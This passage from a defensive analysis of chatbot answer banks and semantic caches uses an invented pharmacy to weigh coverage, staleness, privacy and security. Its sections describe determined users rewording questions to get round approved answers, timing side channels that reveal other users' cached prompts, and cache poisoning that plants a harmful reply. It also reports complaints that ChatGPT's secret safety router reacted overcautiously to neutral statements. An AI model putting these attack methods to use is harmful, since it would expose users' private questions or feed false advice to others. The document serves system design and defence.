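Here c is coverage, a is the chance that an approved answer harms the person who receives it (usually through a false hit), and g is the same chance for a generated reply. Suppose c is 60%, a is 0.1% and g is 2%. The harm rate is then 0.86%, or 860 customers in 100,000, compared with 2,000 if the model generated every reply.

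This is optimistic if the model makes most of its mistakes on rare questions, which the bank doesn't cover. If g were 1% on the covered questions and 3.5% on the rest, the model alone would still harm 2,000 customers, and the bank would reduce that only to 1,460.

High coverage doesn't protect against a determined user. Coverage measures how often ordinary questions match an approved answer, and this user chooses questions that don't. Even if the pharmacy's approved answers cover 99% of traffic, many wordings will still match none of them. Once the user finds one, the chance of a harmful reply depends on the generator's own safeguards, as it would if the pharmacy had no approved answers.

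Raising the similarity threshold makes this easier because more wordings go to the model, but it also protects honest customers from false hits.

The generator's safeguards can be weak. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) sent 11,712 prompts about food and eating disorders to three small open models in *Food Noise & False Safety*. None consistently refused when any advice would have been unsafe. A clinician on the research team rated 268 of the replies. The clinician judged up to about 30% of replies to neutral requests unsafe, and up to 68.2% of replies in risky contexts, such as when the user disclosed an eating disorder or gave a misleading reason for asking.

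These models date from 2024 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models. The results are more relevant to a company that picks a small model to save money. TweakLLM uses one of the three, Llama 3.1 8B, to edit stored answers.

The pharmacy's fallback generally adds little danger when it gives general information, because a determined user can get unreviewed text from any public chatbot. It adds more when it promises a refund or states a dose under the pharmacy's name, which the customer may trust more or show to somebody else. Not all users who persist are hostile. Someone with an eating disorder may keep asking for diet advice because of the illness, and that is the person Tessa's designers most wanted to protect.

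If the system stores the reply that such a user obtains, it may also send that reply to other customers, which is the same kind of problem as a planted cache entry.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

The pharmacy could use a classifier to assess the risk of each message, given the earlier conversation, before looking for an approved answer. The result would determine which fallbacks are available. Because the check comes first, users can't avoid it by rewording a question until no approved answer matches. It can also catch cases where the stored reply would be harmful, such as the scripted praise for "Don't eat."

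Reddy and Reddy (2025), in *Preventing Another Tessa*, propose a version with two thresholds. The system blocks messages with risk scores above the higher threshold, allows those below the lower one, and sends the rest for review or clarification. If a check doesn't return a clear result, the user doesn't get the generated reply. They tested their overall design on synthetic examples and excluded deliberate attacks from its scope, so its success in those tests doesn't show that it would stop a determined user. A classifier also depends on wording, so someone who can reword a question to miss the answer bank may also be able to make it look harmless.

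False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose 1,000 of the pharmacy's 100,000 monthly questions are risky, and the classifier flags 95% of them and 3% of the others. It flags 950 risky questions and 2,970 harmless ones, so about three in four flagged customers have asked nothing dangerous. Giving every flagged customer three minutes with a pharmacist would take 196 hours a month. Refusing to answer them would leave 2,970 customers with harmless questions without help each month.

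A false alarm from Tessa's crisis check went badly for one user. She wrote that by talking negatively about her body she was "only hurting myself with these conversations", which triggered a question about suicide. The user answered no, but the chatbot kept looping. After ten more lines she wrote "I broke the bot" and never came back. Chan and colleagues kept the check because it might catch a real crisis, but they switched off less important triggers.

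Turning off the fallback to generation for chosen topics is a stronger defence. The pharmacy could let the model write about parking and deliveries but never about medicines. If no approved answer fit a question about medicines, the system would send the user to a menu or a pharmacist. A user might disguise such a question as something else, so it is safer to turn generation off by default and allow it only for topics on an approved list. Questions that the system can't classify then get no generated reply, including many that are harmless but unusual.

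The owner also has to be sure that a closed fallback stays closed, and NEDA was not sure of this. After every upgrade, the pharmacy could send the chatbot a few hundred questions it has no approved answer for and check that every reply appears word for word in the approved texts. Even one sentence that does not appear there would be a warning. This test might have revealed Tessa's new feature months before Maxwell found it.

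Where the model does write replies, they need the same safeguards as the approved answers. If the approved answer about ibuprofen warns about ulcers, a generated reply about ibuprofen should too, and a mention of self-harm should bring the same response whether or not the message matches an approved answer. A user who wants an unreviewed reply will look for the weaker route, so companies shouldn't spend less on safeguards for generated replies just because they handle fewer requests. With equal safeguards, users also gain little by deliberately avoiding the approved answers.

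Finally, the system can check for repeated rewording. Reddy and Reddy criticise chatbots that judge each message separately, because several borderline requests may together reveal a risk that none shows alone. The pharmacy could count how often a customer has reworded the same question and stop generating answers after the third attempt. It would have to keep more personal data to recognise the customer on another day.

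Most people who reword a question are trying to be understood. Some are following the chatbot's own request to "please rephrase", a common fallback. Others are writing in their second language, or have received an approved answer that didn't help. Suppose that 3,000 customers a month reword a question three times, and 30 of them are trying to get around the approved answers. Blocking all 3,000 would stop 99 honest customers for every one who is trying to get around the system. Sending them to a pharmacist after the third attempt would get the honest customers the help they wanted, and the other 30 still wouldn't get an unreviewed reply. At three minutes per customer, this would take 150 hours of pharmacists' time a month.

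### How people react when a system switches routes

In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a safety router in ChatGPT. When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system could switch to a different model for that message. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT named the model only if the user asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI had first presented the idea as a safeguard for "acute distress", but The Decoder pointed out that Turley's description covered far more conversations.

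Subscribers objected to the switching and the secrecy. One, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". On OpenAI's forum, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a user reported that a question about office politics at an imaginary company had triggered the switch. Some complaints may have come from people the router was meant to help. According to The Decoder, neurodivergent people and people under stress, some of whom used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts, reported more blocked content and overcautious reactions to neutral statements.

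Complaints can't show how many users minded, or whether the router prevented harm. Many critics also wanted an older model, GPT-4o, because they preferred its tone. OpenAI was switching between two models that both wrote fresh replies, so people might react differently to an approved answer from a pharmacist.

The complaints do suggest that secrecy made matters worse. After the earlier launch of GPT-5, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that AI companies should let users choose the model or, when they can't, at least show which one is in use. The pharmacy can't let customers turn off its checks on questions about medicines, but it can label each reply "approved by a pharmacist" or "written by AI" and, when it offers a person instead, explain why.

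A determined user could also see from the labels when the rewording had worked, but this is a minor drawback if both routes have the same safeguards. The labels would be far more useful to a customer like the father with the sick child, who would know whether a pharmacist had approved the advice before he acted on it.

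## Keeping approved answers current

A stale answer is one that was right when someone approved or stored it but has since become wrong. It can still truthfully carry the label "approved by a pharmacist." Better matching doesn't solve this, because a stale answer still fits the customer's question exactly, so a verifier that compares the two will let it through.

### How a good answer goes stale

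A manufacturer may recall a children's syrup, or a night helpline may close. The invented pharmacy may not hear about it for days, and nothing in its own files changes when it happens.

Sometimes the organisation changes its own policy. If the pharmacy cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, it knows the date in advance. But the manager who makes the decision may not know that a dozen approved answers mention refunds, including one about faulty thermometers.

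An outdated answer is harder to notice when the safety standard has changed, because every fact in it may still be correct. Suppose that after an overdose, the pharmacy requires every reply about painkillers to include the number of a poisons helpline. Its engineers change the model's instructions, ask the model 50 questions, and find the number in all 50 replies. But the dynamic tier still holds replies that the model wrote a month earlier, and the system keeps sending them. The engineers' test doesn't reveal these replies because it bypasses the cache. The approved answers also lack the number, because the pharmacists signed them under the old rule.

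### Deciding when to stop sending an answer

| Method | When the system stops sending an answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | After the same period for every answer | Some answers go stale sooner, and others expire while still correct |
| Expiry by type of question | After a period chosen for that type | An answer can still change early |
| Withdrawal triggered by a source | When a document behind the answer changes | It misses changes that reach no linked document |
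| Scheduled review | When a reviewer rejects the answer on a set date | A wrong answer can stay in use until that date |

Suppose every stored answer expires after 30 days, and 1,000 customers a month ask about ibuprofen and paracetamol. If the advice changes at a random moment, the old answer stays in use for 15 more days on average, and about 500 customers receive it. Cutting the expiry period to one day reduces that to about 17 customers. Daily renewal takes little work if a model does it, but pharmacists would have to approve all 500 stored answers again every day.

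Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads*, argue that how long a system keeps an answer should depend on the type of question. With a single limit of one hour, a system discards programming answers that would stay correct for months and still sends old share prices. They propose seven days for code and five minutes for financial data. Even five minutes may be too long, because they put the rate of change for share prices, news and weather at 80% an hour. At a steady rate, about one answer in eight would change within five minutes.

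A system can avoid guessing whether a stored answer is out of date if it knows which documents the answer depends on. Zeng and Jin (2026) built FinCacheServe, a cache for answers to questions about company filings. It records the document versions, passages and calculations behind each answer. When a filing changes, the system withdraws every answer that depends on it. In a test with 208 requests, a cache with fixed expiry sent 46 replies that relied on outdated material. FinCacheServe sent none and still answered 53% of requests without calling the model. These counts don't measure whether the answers were right.

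FinCacheServe also does not reuse an answer if the model or its settings have changed. The pharmacy could extend this to its safety rules by storing the rules' version number with every reply. When the rules changed, the system would discard all older replies in the dynamic tier and list the approved answers that pharmacists needed to reread.

A stricter approach is to check the sources again at every request. Shah (2026), in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a system that retrieves the current documents and sends a stored answer only if the question is similar, the documents are largely the same and in the same version, and at least 60% of the answer's main words appear in those documents. Shah altered numbers in the source documents and sent 200 questions from multi-turn conversations. An ordinary semantic cache gave wrong stored answers to 103 of the questions,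 while Shah's system did so for three.

Shah's system sent only four stored answers, and three were wrong. A model had written the answers and nobody had reviewed them. Staleness doesn't seem to have caused the errors, because Shah counted no stale hits, and updating the sources can't correct an answer that was wrong from the start.

In Shah's tests, the results depended almost entirely on the comparison of words, and removing the version check barely changed them. The pharmacy should still use a version check. If a new leaflet lowered the daily limit for ibuprofen, nearly every other word of the approved answer would still match the leaflet, so the answer would easily pass a 60% test, but the version check would catch the change.

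A system that withdraws stored text whenever its source changes will also do so for changes that don't matter, such as a corrected typing error in a leaflet. An unreviewed reply can be regenerated with one more call to the model, but withdrawing an approved answer could replace good advice with whatever the fallback produces. It is usually better for the system to alert the answer's owner, and to withdraw the answer at once only if a dose or a warning has changed.

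Scheduled review catches some of the problems that automatic methods miss, such as a disconnected phone number or advice that no longer meets the safety standard. Rereading 500 answers at ten minutes each takes about 83 hours. Bank of America refreshes the answers in Ask Merrill every year, but if that were the only safeguard, a mistake would last six months on average. If 1,000 customers asked the affected question each month, about 6,000 would get the wrong answer in that time.

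### FreshCache: estimating staleness from age

FreshCache, designed for chatbots that search the web, replaces the expiry date with an estimate of the chance that an answer is out of date (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, July 2026). Mansoor and colleagues collected 8,072 questions, saved the web pages that a search returned for each, and fetched the pages again after one hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and seven days. They counted a page as changed if its main text differed at all.

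They sorted the questions into five classes and gave each a half-life, the time after which a page has a 50% chance of having changed. They fitted four of the half-lives to the observed changes and assumed a value for the fifth, which was the shortest.

| Class | Typical questions | Half-life | Longest reuse of an answer with a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless | History, definitions | 22 days | 2.2 days |
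| Slow | Facts about companies and policies | 16 days | 1.6 days |
| Medium | Finance, news | 15 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Fast | Live scores, prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes |
| Real-time | Traffic, weather | 30 seconds (assumed) | Never reused |

The last column follows from a formula. If a page has half-life h, the chance that it is still unchanged at age t is 2^(−t/h), which is one half after one half-life and one quarter after two. Mansoor and colleagues assume that answers go stale faster than single pages, and multiply the exponent by 1.5:

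P(stale) = 1 − 2^(−1.5t/h)

FreshCache reuses an answer only while this probability is at most 10%. Setting P(stale) to 0.1 gives 2^(−1.5t/h) = 0.9, and therefore

t = h × log₂(1/0.9) / 1.5 ≈ 0.101 × h

An answer can therefore be reused for about a tenth of its half-life, which is about 1.6 days for a half-life of 16 days and about 1.5 hours for one of 15 hours. The factor of 1.5 is a judgement rather than a measurement, but Mansoor and colleagues' results hardly changed when they varied it between 1 and 2.

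If an answer is too old, FreshCache may still reuse the web addresses from the earlier search (with a limit of 20%) or the saved text of individual pages (with a limit of 35%). The model then writes a new reply from that material.

Mansoor and colleagues simulated 31,201 questions, most of them paraphrases, and compared several caches at 24 hours:

| System | Reuses whose pages had changed | Searches avoided |
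|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry for each class | 14.9% | 72% |
| vCache, which learns a threshold for each stored question | 7.2% | 47% |
| SCALM, which favours popular entries | 5.2% | 96% |
| FreshCache's three stores with fixed expiry | 23.1% | 99% |
| FreshCache with the formula | 3.3% | 98% |
| FreshCache with a trained model | 0.1% | 97% |

The last version estimates the risk with a small neural network, whose inputs also include how often a website changes and what kind of answer the question needs. The 3.3% comes from a stricter test than one using the half-lives in the earlier table, because Mansoor and colleagues fitted the formula to the first hour's changes and tested it on the full day's. When they fitted and tested it on the same day's changes, the result was 1.4%.

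FreshCache sent a stored answer to only about a third of the questions when it used the formula, and to about 13% when it used the trained model. For nearly all the others, the savings came from skipping the search, and the language model still wrote a fresh reply.

The error rates also leave out false hits, because an answer to the wrong question would count as a success in the table as long as its web pages hadn't changed. FreshCache accepts a similarity of just 0.40 for answers and relies on a filter that compares the names in the two questions. The filter let through "Who did King Oedipus marry?" and "Which Beatle produced Life of Brian?", a pair that scored 0.948.

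On two outside collections of questions, FreshCache did much worse. In one, the trained version reused answers for 15.6% of questions, and 29.2% of those reuses gave a wrong answer that a fresh search would have avoided. In the other, which covered sports, finance and current events, it reused almost nothing. The formula did better there, reusing answers for 25.1% of questions, but 16.3% of those reuses were wrong because the stored answer was out of date. Mansoor and colleagues recommend the formula wherever traffic differs from the data that trained the network. Before adopting either version, an owner would need to measure its errors on their own customers' questions.

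### What the half-lives measure

A page can change without affecting the answer, for instance when a banner rotates or a view counter goes up. Mansoor and colleagues used a language model to assess whether the stored answer would become wrong in 396 cases where a page had changed within 24 hours. The model classified only 34.3% of the changes as making the answer wrong, ranging from 4.5% for timeless questions to 67% for real-time ones.

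This makes the half-lives conservative, because they measure how quickly pages change rather than how quickly answers become wrong. Timeless facts have a half-life of 22 days by this measure, even though the facts themselves rarely change. In the slow class, 11 of 53 changes mattered. If changes arrive at random and only that share matters, the half-life of an answer is closer to 77 days than 16, and the 10% limit would allow about eight days of reuse instead of 1.6. This estimate is rough because the sample and the model that judged it were both small.

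Some of the pages that change most often, such as live scoreboards, blocked the program that was fetching them, so it didn't record their changes. The three-hour half-life for fast questions may therefore be too long.

Giving the pharmacy's refund answer a half-life of 16 days would be a mistake, even though the slow class includes facts about policies. The formula is based on change being equally likely at every hour, which is reasonable for a stranger's website. But the pharmacy chooses the day its refund policy changes, and its answer stays correct until then.

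Rechecking 500 answers every 1.6 days, at ten minutes each, would also take pharmacists about 1,500 hours a month, nearly as long as checking all 100,000 replies individually. And a 10% chance of being out of date is far too high for dosing information. For reviewed texts, the pharmacy should rely on linked sources and named owners, and use estimates like FreshCache's only for the replies in its dynamic tier.

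### Fresh replies can be out of date too

Freshly generated answers can also be out of date. A model's training data stops at some point, and the model may repeat what was true then. If it searches the web first, it may find an old page.

Voting rules are a good test of whether a chatbot's answers are current, because they change often and a voter who follows the old ones can lose their vote. In November 2026, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of the October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. That figure doesn't separate outdated answers from those that were never correct.

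de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, counted them separately. In June 2026 they put questions about voting in ten US states to six chatbots, all with web search turned on. Of the English answers, 6% were outdated and another 6% were inaccurate in other ways. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest share of outdated answers, at 20%. They chose the states partly because the rules had changed recently or were in dispute, so the rates are probably higher than for the country as a whole.

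Some of the outdated answers could have caused people to lose their vote. If officials in Arizona can't match the signature on a postal ballot, the voter had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix the problem. Five of the six chatbots gave the old deadline of five business days. For the election on Tuesday 3 November, that would be Tuesday 10 November, two days after the actual deadline. In Pennsylvania, a court had ruled in 2025 that a missing or wrong date on the envelope can't by itself disqualify a ballot. All six chatbots gave the old rule in English, Spanish or both.

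Chatbots that cited no sources, probably because they hadn't searched, gave complete answers only about a third of the time. But searching doesn't guarantee a current answer. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to look for outdated PDFs and pages from earlier elections still online. Many of these were presumably correct when officials published them, so a newly generated answer can be out of date because someone else left an old approved text online.

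In 2024, testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of the AI models' answers inaccurate, and one model generated the false claim that Californians could vote by text message. That year, Anthropic showed users a fixed pop-up that directed them to TurboVote, a voting information service, instead of relying on its model, which it said wasn't trained often enough to give real-time information about elections. CyberScoop reports that newer systems handle basic facts better, though not reliably enough to be a voter's main source.

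The approved pop-up answer gave no deadline, so a change of deadline couldn't make it out of date. The pharmacy can write some of its answers the same way. For example, "Our opening hours are on your branch's page" stays accurate longer than a list of hours, although someone still has to keep the page current and check that the link works.

When the owner of an answer bank hears of a court ruling on envelope dates, they can search the bank for every answer about those dates and correct them. With fresh generation, the owner can change the model's instructions or sources, but can only check a sample of replies to see whether the correction worked. Storing answers doesn't help the owner learn of a ruling any sooner than generating them does.

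### Correcting an answer in a hurry

The review that makes an approved answer safer also delays its correction. Suppose a pharmacist learns that the ibuprofen answer is dangerous for people who take a certain blood-pressure medicine, and a full review takes three days. If 1,000 customers a month ask the question, about 100 will read the faulty answer before the corrected one is ready.

The pharmacist could rewrite the answer alone and release it at once. But a tired person working quickly may introduce another error, and the answer would be labelled as reviewed when it hadn't been. Withdrawing the answer and sending those 100 customers to a pharmacist would take about five hours at three minutes each, which is clearly worth it for a medicine.

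For a wrong closing time, a quick correction is better, because a second mistake would do little harm. If customers urgently need some answer before the full review is finished, two pharmacists could approve a short interim text that expires automatically after a week unless the review confirms it.

Removing the entry from the static tier is not enough. An emergency withdrawal should do the following:

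1. Block the question as well as the text. With the old answer gone, the nearest remaining question might be the one about ibuprofen and aspirin, and the customer could get a false hit. The dynamic tier might hold an old reply on the subject, or the model might write a new one with the same mistake.
2. Send a holding message that reviewers approved long before the emergency, such as "We are checking our advice on this. Please speak to a pharmacist before taking these medicines together."
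3. Remove every copy. These include translations, plain-language versions, sentences that the system quotes elsewhere, entries that a verifier promoted under other wordings, and examples that the system gives to the model. Replies that the model wrote with the old answer in its prompt have to go too.
4. Ask the question in several wordings and languages, through the same website that customers use, to confirm that the old advice has gone.
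5. Find out who received the faulty answer, and warn those whom the pharmacy can lawfully contact if the mistake could hurt them.
6. Record who withdrew the answer, when and why, and set a deadline for the full review, so that the holding message doesn't become permanent.

A single pharmacist can withdraw an answer, so the pharmacy will sometimes withdraw a correct one. Customers will then have to wait for a pharmacist until someone restores it. Restoring the same version can be quick because reviewers have already approved it, but a second pharmacist should confirm that nothing was wrong with it.

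## What shared caches can leak, and how they can be corrupted

To warn customers about a faulty answer, the pharmacy needs some record of who asked what. The risk in keeping customers' words depends on where the system keeps them. The invented pharmacy has three stores:

| Store | Who adds to it | What it holds about customers | Who can see the contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer bank | Pharmacists | Nothing, if they write it without customer data | Every customer |
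| Chat logs, which the analyst searches for common questions | Customers, by typing | Everything they typed | Staff, and anyone who steals the logs or gets them through a court |
| Dynamic tier | The model, when it answers customers | Their questions, and any details that a reply repeats | Potentially every customer |

A thief who copied the answer bank would get 500 texts that the pharmacy already sends to anyone who asks. The logs contain many private details, but the chatbot never sends them to customers. The dynamic tier is more likely to leak private details, because it can send one customer an answer based on what another typed.

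An answer bank can also contain customer data from the logs used to build it. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, each question in the static tier was a user's own sentence from earlier traffic. If a pharmacist writes a new wording instead, personal details that the analyst overlooked can't enter the bank.

### One customer's details in another's reply

A semantic cache can pass on private details while working as its developers intended. Suppose Anna asks a pharmacy's chatbot, "Is my prescription ready?" The model looks up her record and writes, "Yes, Anna, your sertraline is ready at the Mill Road branch," and the system stores the reply. When the next customer types the same words, the similarity is 1, so the system sends him the stored reply, and he learns that somebody called Anna takes an antidepressant. To prevent this, the pharmacy should never put a reply that draws on a customer's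 record into a shared cache, and can use a template instead.

Bugs can have the same effect. In December 2025, LG Uplus, a South Korean phone company, exposed customers' data through its AI call assistant, ixi-O. The Asia Business Daily's *"Operator's Carelessness"... Personal Information Leak from LG Uplus AI Assistant 'IXIO'* attributes the leak to a cache configuration error made during work to improve the service. For about 15 hours, 101 people who had just installed or reinstalled the app could see 36 other customers' call summaries, call times and the phone numbers of the people they had spoken to. LG Uplus notified the affected customers and reported the leak to the data protection regulator.

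This store held private summaries, not an answer bank. The Asia Business Daily reported that LG Uplus kept the summaries on its servers for up to six months, with customers' consent, so that people could still read them after changing phones. The company had promoted the app as processing calls on the phone itself, so some customers may not have realised that a server held anything.

ChatGPT had a similar failure in March 2023. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that its servers kept user information in a cache to avoid querying the database for every request. If the server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the cached data for that request stayed in the connection, and the next request to use it could receive that data. Usually this caused an error, but sometimes the data was the right type for the second request and looked valid. Some users saw the titles of other people's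 chats. The bug may also have exposed names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

In both cases, each piece of data belonged to one customer and the software should have shown it only to that customer, so deciding to separate customers' data is not enough. One of OpenAI's fixes is worth copying. Just before using cached data, the software checks that the data belongs to the user who made the request. The same bugs in an answer bank could have sent people the wrong answer, which can be dangerous, but the answer would not have contained another customer's details.

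### What response times reveal

An attacker can also learn from a cache's response times without seeing anyone's private text. A hit comes back in milliseconds, while a miss takes as long as generating a reply. A fast reply therefore suggests that somebody has recently asked a similar question.

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, were the first to show this for semantic caches. Using GPTCache with its default settings, they could tell hits from misses with 81.4% accuracy after one attempt and 95.4% after five. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, ran a similar test with 40 medical topics and three models, with and without a defence that they had designed:

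| What the attacker tries to find out | Success by guessing | Success with no defence | Success against Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anybody asked about a given topic | 50% | 99.2% | 47 to 54% |
| Which of 10 topics somebody asked about | 10% | 96 to 99% | 4 to 13% |
| Which of 40 topics somebody asked about | 2.5% | 54 to 62% | 1 to 3% |

False alarms would make it harder for an attacker to draw conclusions. Even after five attempts, Song and colleagues mistook 5.6% of misses for hits. At that rate, an attacker who tested 1,000 questions, ten of them in the cache, would get about 55 false alarms. Even if they spotted all ten cached questions, only about 15% of the apparent hits would be real.

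A hit also doesn't reveal who asked. Learning that one of a pharmacy's tens of thousands of customers asked about antidepressants reveals little, but if a company with 20 employees runs a health assistant for its staff, a manager could probably guess who asked. A question that contains a name gives away more in either case.

### Caches that belong to the model's provider

The company that supplies the pharmacy's model may run a prompt cache, which speeds up replies to prompts that share an opening. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 17 providers in September and October 2024. The researchers sent long prompts from one account, then prompts with the same openings from another, and compared the response times with those for new prompts. They found caching at eight providers, and at seven of these a prompt from one customer sped up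 the reply to an unrelated customer. At least five providers made changes after hearing the results.

At two of the seven providers, OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model. Even a chatbot that sends only approved answers may pass every question through the provider's shared cache when it looks for a match. But the audit used prompts of 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Most questions to a pharmacy have fewer than 30, and the audit doesn't show that prompts this short would leak.

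Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Where the Savings Go* that commercial services now limit each cache to one organisation, workspace or account. This keeps the pharmacy's cache separate from those of other companies, but its customers still share one, because all their questions reach the provider through the pharmacy's account. Sun and Xiao recommend that whoever knows which users should be kept apart, in this case the pharmacy, should tell the provider.

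Mirage keeps the cache shared but tries to hide its hits. In a semantic cache, it looks for a user who quickly asks about many different things in one subject area, as an attacker testing guesses would. It then delays hits in that area so that they take as long as misses. In the tests, it delayed no ordinary customers. Yan and Zhang don't claim that it hides everything from the first few guesses, and one guess may be enough for the manager of those 20 employees.

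Sun and Xiao found that an attacker can detect hits in a prompt cache even when the hits themselves are hidden. A hit saves work, so the requests waiting behind it finish sooner, and the attacker can time those instead. On one server at up to half its capacity, a single test showed whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache, with an "advantage" of at least 0.98. The advantage is the chance of answering "yes" when the text is there minus the chance of answering "yes" when it isn't, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Sun and Xiao also proved that if ordinary users can learn nothing about other people's text, they can't get faster replies because that text is cached, so only the provider benefits from sharing.

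They didn't test Mirage, but its prompt-cache version may have the same weakness, because Mirage also lets the processor move straight on to other requests while it holds back a reply.

### Why a hit in a read-only bank reveals so little

The contents of a read-only bank don't depend on what customers ask. If someone asks about the morning-after pill and gets an instant reply, they learn that the pharmacists have written an answer about it, which is no secret. The reply would have been just as fast if no other customer had ever used the chatbot.

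This holds only for the bank itself. If a question has no match in the bank and goes on to the dynamic tier, the response time can reveal other customers' questions. A server that keeps recently used answers in faster memory could also leak a little about which ones people have just read. The choice of topics can reveal what people asked if the owner based it on a small group's questions. If a village clinic's bank includes an answer about a rare disease, the neighbours may guess that someone in the village asked about it.

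Promotion brings back the risk because it stores an approved answer in the dynamic tier under a user's own words. Suppose one promoted wording is "how long have I got to take the morning-after pill, it was Saturday with Marek". If Marek's wife later typed something similar, she could get an instant reply, whereas before the promotion she would have had to wait for the model. The reply contains only approved text, but its speed suggests that somebody has asked about Marek.

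If a pharmacist already confirms each promotion, that pharmacist can remove this risk by rewriting the question, for example as "How soon must I take the morning-after pill?" The pharmacy could then add the new wordings to the read-only bank once a week. A fast reply would reveal only that the pharmacists had approved that wording. However, some customers would wait up to a week longer for the approved answer.

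### When a court asks for the logs

Logs can also leave the company through theft or a court order. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in 2025 a court ordered it to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered even chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. OpenAI no longer had to keep new conversations after 26 September 2025, but it still held some data from April to September 2025.

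The news organisations also asked for ChatGPT conversations, first 1.4 billion and later 20 million, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). The 20 million were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI said it would remove personal details before handing them over. OpenAI proposed searching the sample for relevant chats instead of handing it all over, but the court refused. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that on 5 January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders to produce all 20 million and rejected OpenAI's privacy objection. OpenAI holds tens of billions of such logs, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

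The preservation order didn't affect business customers with agreements under which OpenAI keeps none of their prompts or replies. The pharmacy could ask for such an agreement, but its own logs and dynamic tier would still hold the conversations, and a court could demand them from the pharmacy.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long organisations may keep such records. Under Article 5, they may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purposes require. Article 17 lets people demand that an organisation erase their data in certain situations, such as when it no longer needs the data. Exceptions include data needed for legal claims.

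Customer data is hard to erase if the system has copied a question into several places. If Anna asks the pharmacy to erase her data, staff have to search the logs, the dynamic tier, any promoted wordings, and the examples that developers used to train a verifier. Her entries in the dynamic tier are hard to find if it doesn't record who asked each question. An answer bank written without customer data contains none of her data.

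Deleting data can also cause legal trouble once a lawsuit has begun. In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The pharmacy is therefore safer if it sets a short retention period early and sticks to it, unless a law or a court requires it to keep something longer. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that part of collecting less data is not keeping it longer than necessary.

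### Planted replies

When a chatbot generates every reply, a person who tricks it into writing something false is usually the only one who sees the result. A shared semantic cache can store that reply and send it to other people. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, which Wu, Wang and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, gives the example of a parent who asks whether a child can have aspirin and receives a planted "yes". Aspirin is linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness in children.

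With only an ordinary user's access, Wu and colleagues planted replies in 82% of attempts on Amazon's AWS, 89% on Microsoft's Azure and 87% on Alibaba's cloud service. They ran the tests on their own copies of the services, so no real customers received the replies. Alibaba confirmed the risk and said it would add a warning to its documentation, while AWS and Microsoft were still investigating when the study appeared. New entries may soon push a planted reply out of a busy cache, but even a short-lived one can reach many people if the question is popular.

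This weakness comes from the matching itself. *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, a January 2026 study of such attacks, argues that a cache has to accept questions that differ from the stored ones, and that this tolerance makes it easier to force a wrong match. The study describes a trade-off between efficiency and security that better embeddings alone won't remove.

Researchers have proposed several checks:

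| Defence | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' check | Whether the stored reply is a likely response to the new question | Caught 81 to 85% of planted replies when the attacker didn't know the cache's settings |
| Deletion Gain | Whether the stored question matches better when part of it is missing | Blocked 82.0 to 98.2% of planted entries, with 5% false alarms |
| LaCache | Whether a fresh reply would begin like the stored one | Cut successful planted hits to near zero and kept over 90% of useful hits |

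Wu and colleagues' check had an F1 score of 0.87. F1 combines the share of planted replies that a check catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Existing filters averaged between 0.37 and 0.53, largely because they examined each message alone, and the attackers' messages could look harmless. The new check works best on factual questions and is weaker on questions such as which product is best, where a planted advertisement can look like a natural reply.

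*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) introduced Deletion Gain, which reduced the overall success rate of the hardest type of attack from 30.0% to 0.6%. A false alarm does little harm in a dynamic tier, because the system has the model generate a new reply.

In *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small model writes about the first 20 tokens of a fresh reply before the system sends a stored one. If the two openings differ too much, the main model answers the question instead. Liang and colleagues prove that this check catches most attacks if the planted reply differs clearly from the correct one and its opening reflects the rest. The drawback is that a model must now run on every cache hit. Like vCache, LaCache uses the model's fresh text as the standard, so it could reject a correct answer from the pharmacists.

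### What a read-only tier can and can't stop

Customers can't add anything to a read-only tier, so they can't plant a reply there, however they word their questions. This is stronger protection than a filter that catches 85% or even 98% of attempts, because the pharmacy doesn't have to recognise the attack.

But the protection covers only that tier. If a question has no match there, the dynamic tier behind it can still send a planted reply. False text could also enter the bank through a stolen staff password, a careless supplier or a forged source document that misleads a reviewer. Review helps with a forged source only if the pharmacist compares it with another source. And if nobody reviews what goes into the tier, it will protect mistakes as well as correct answers.

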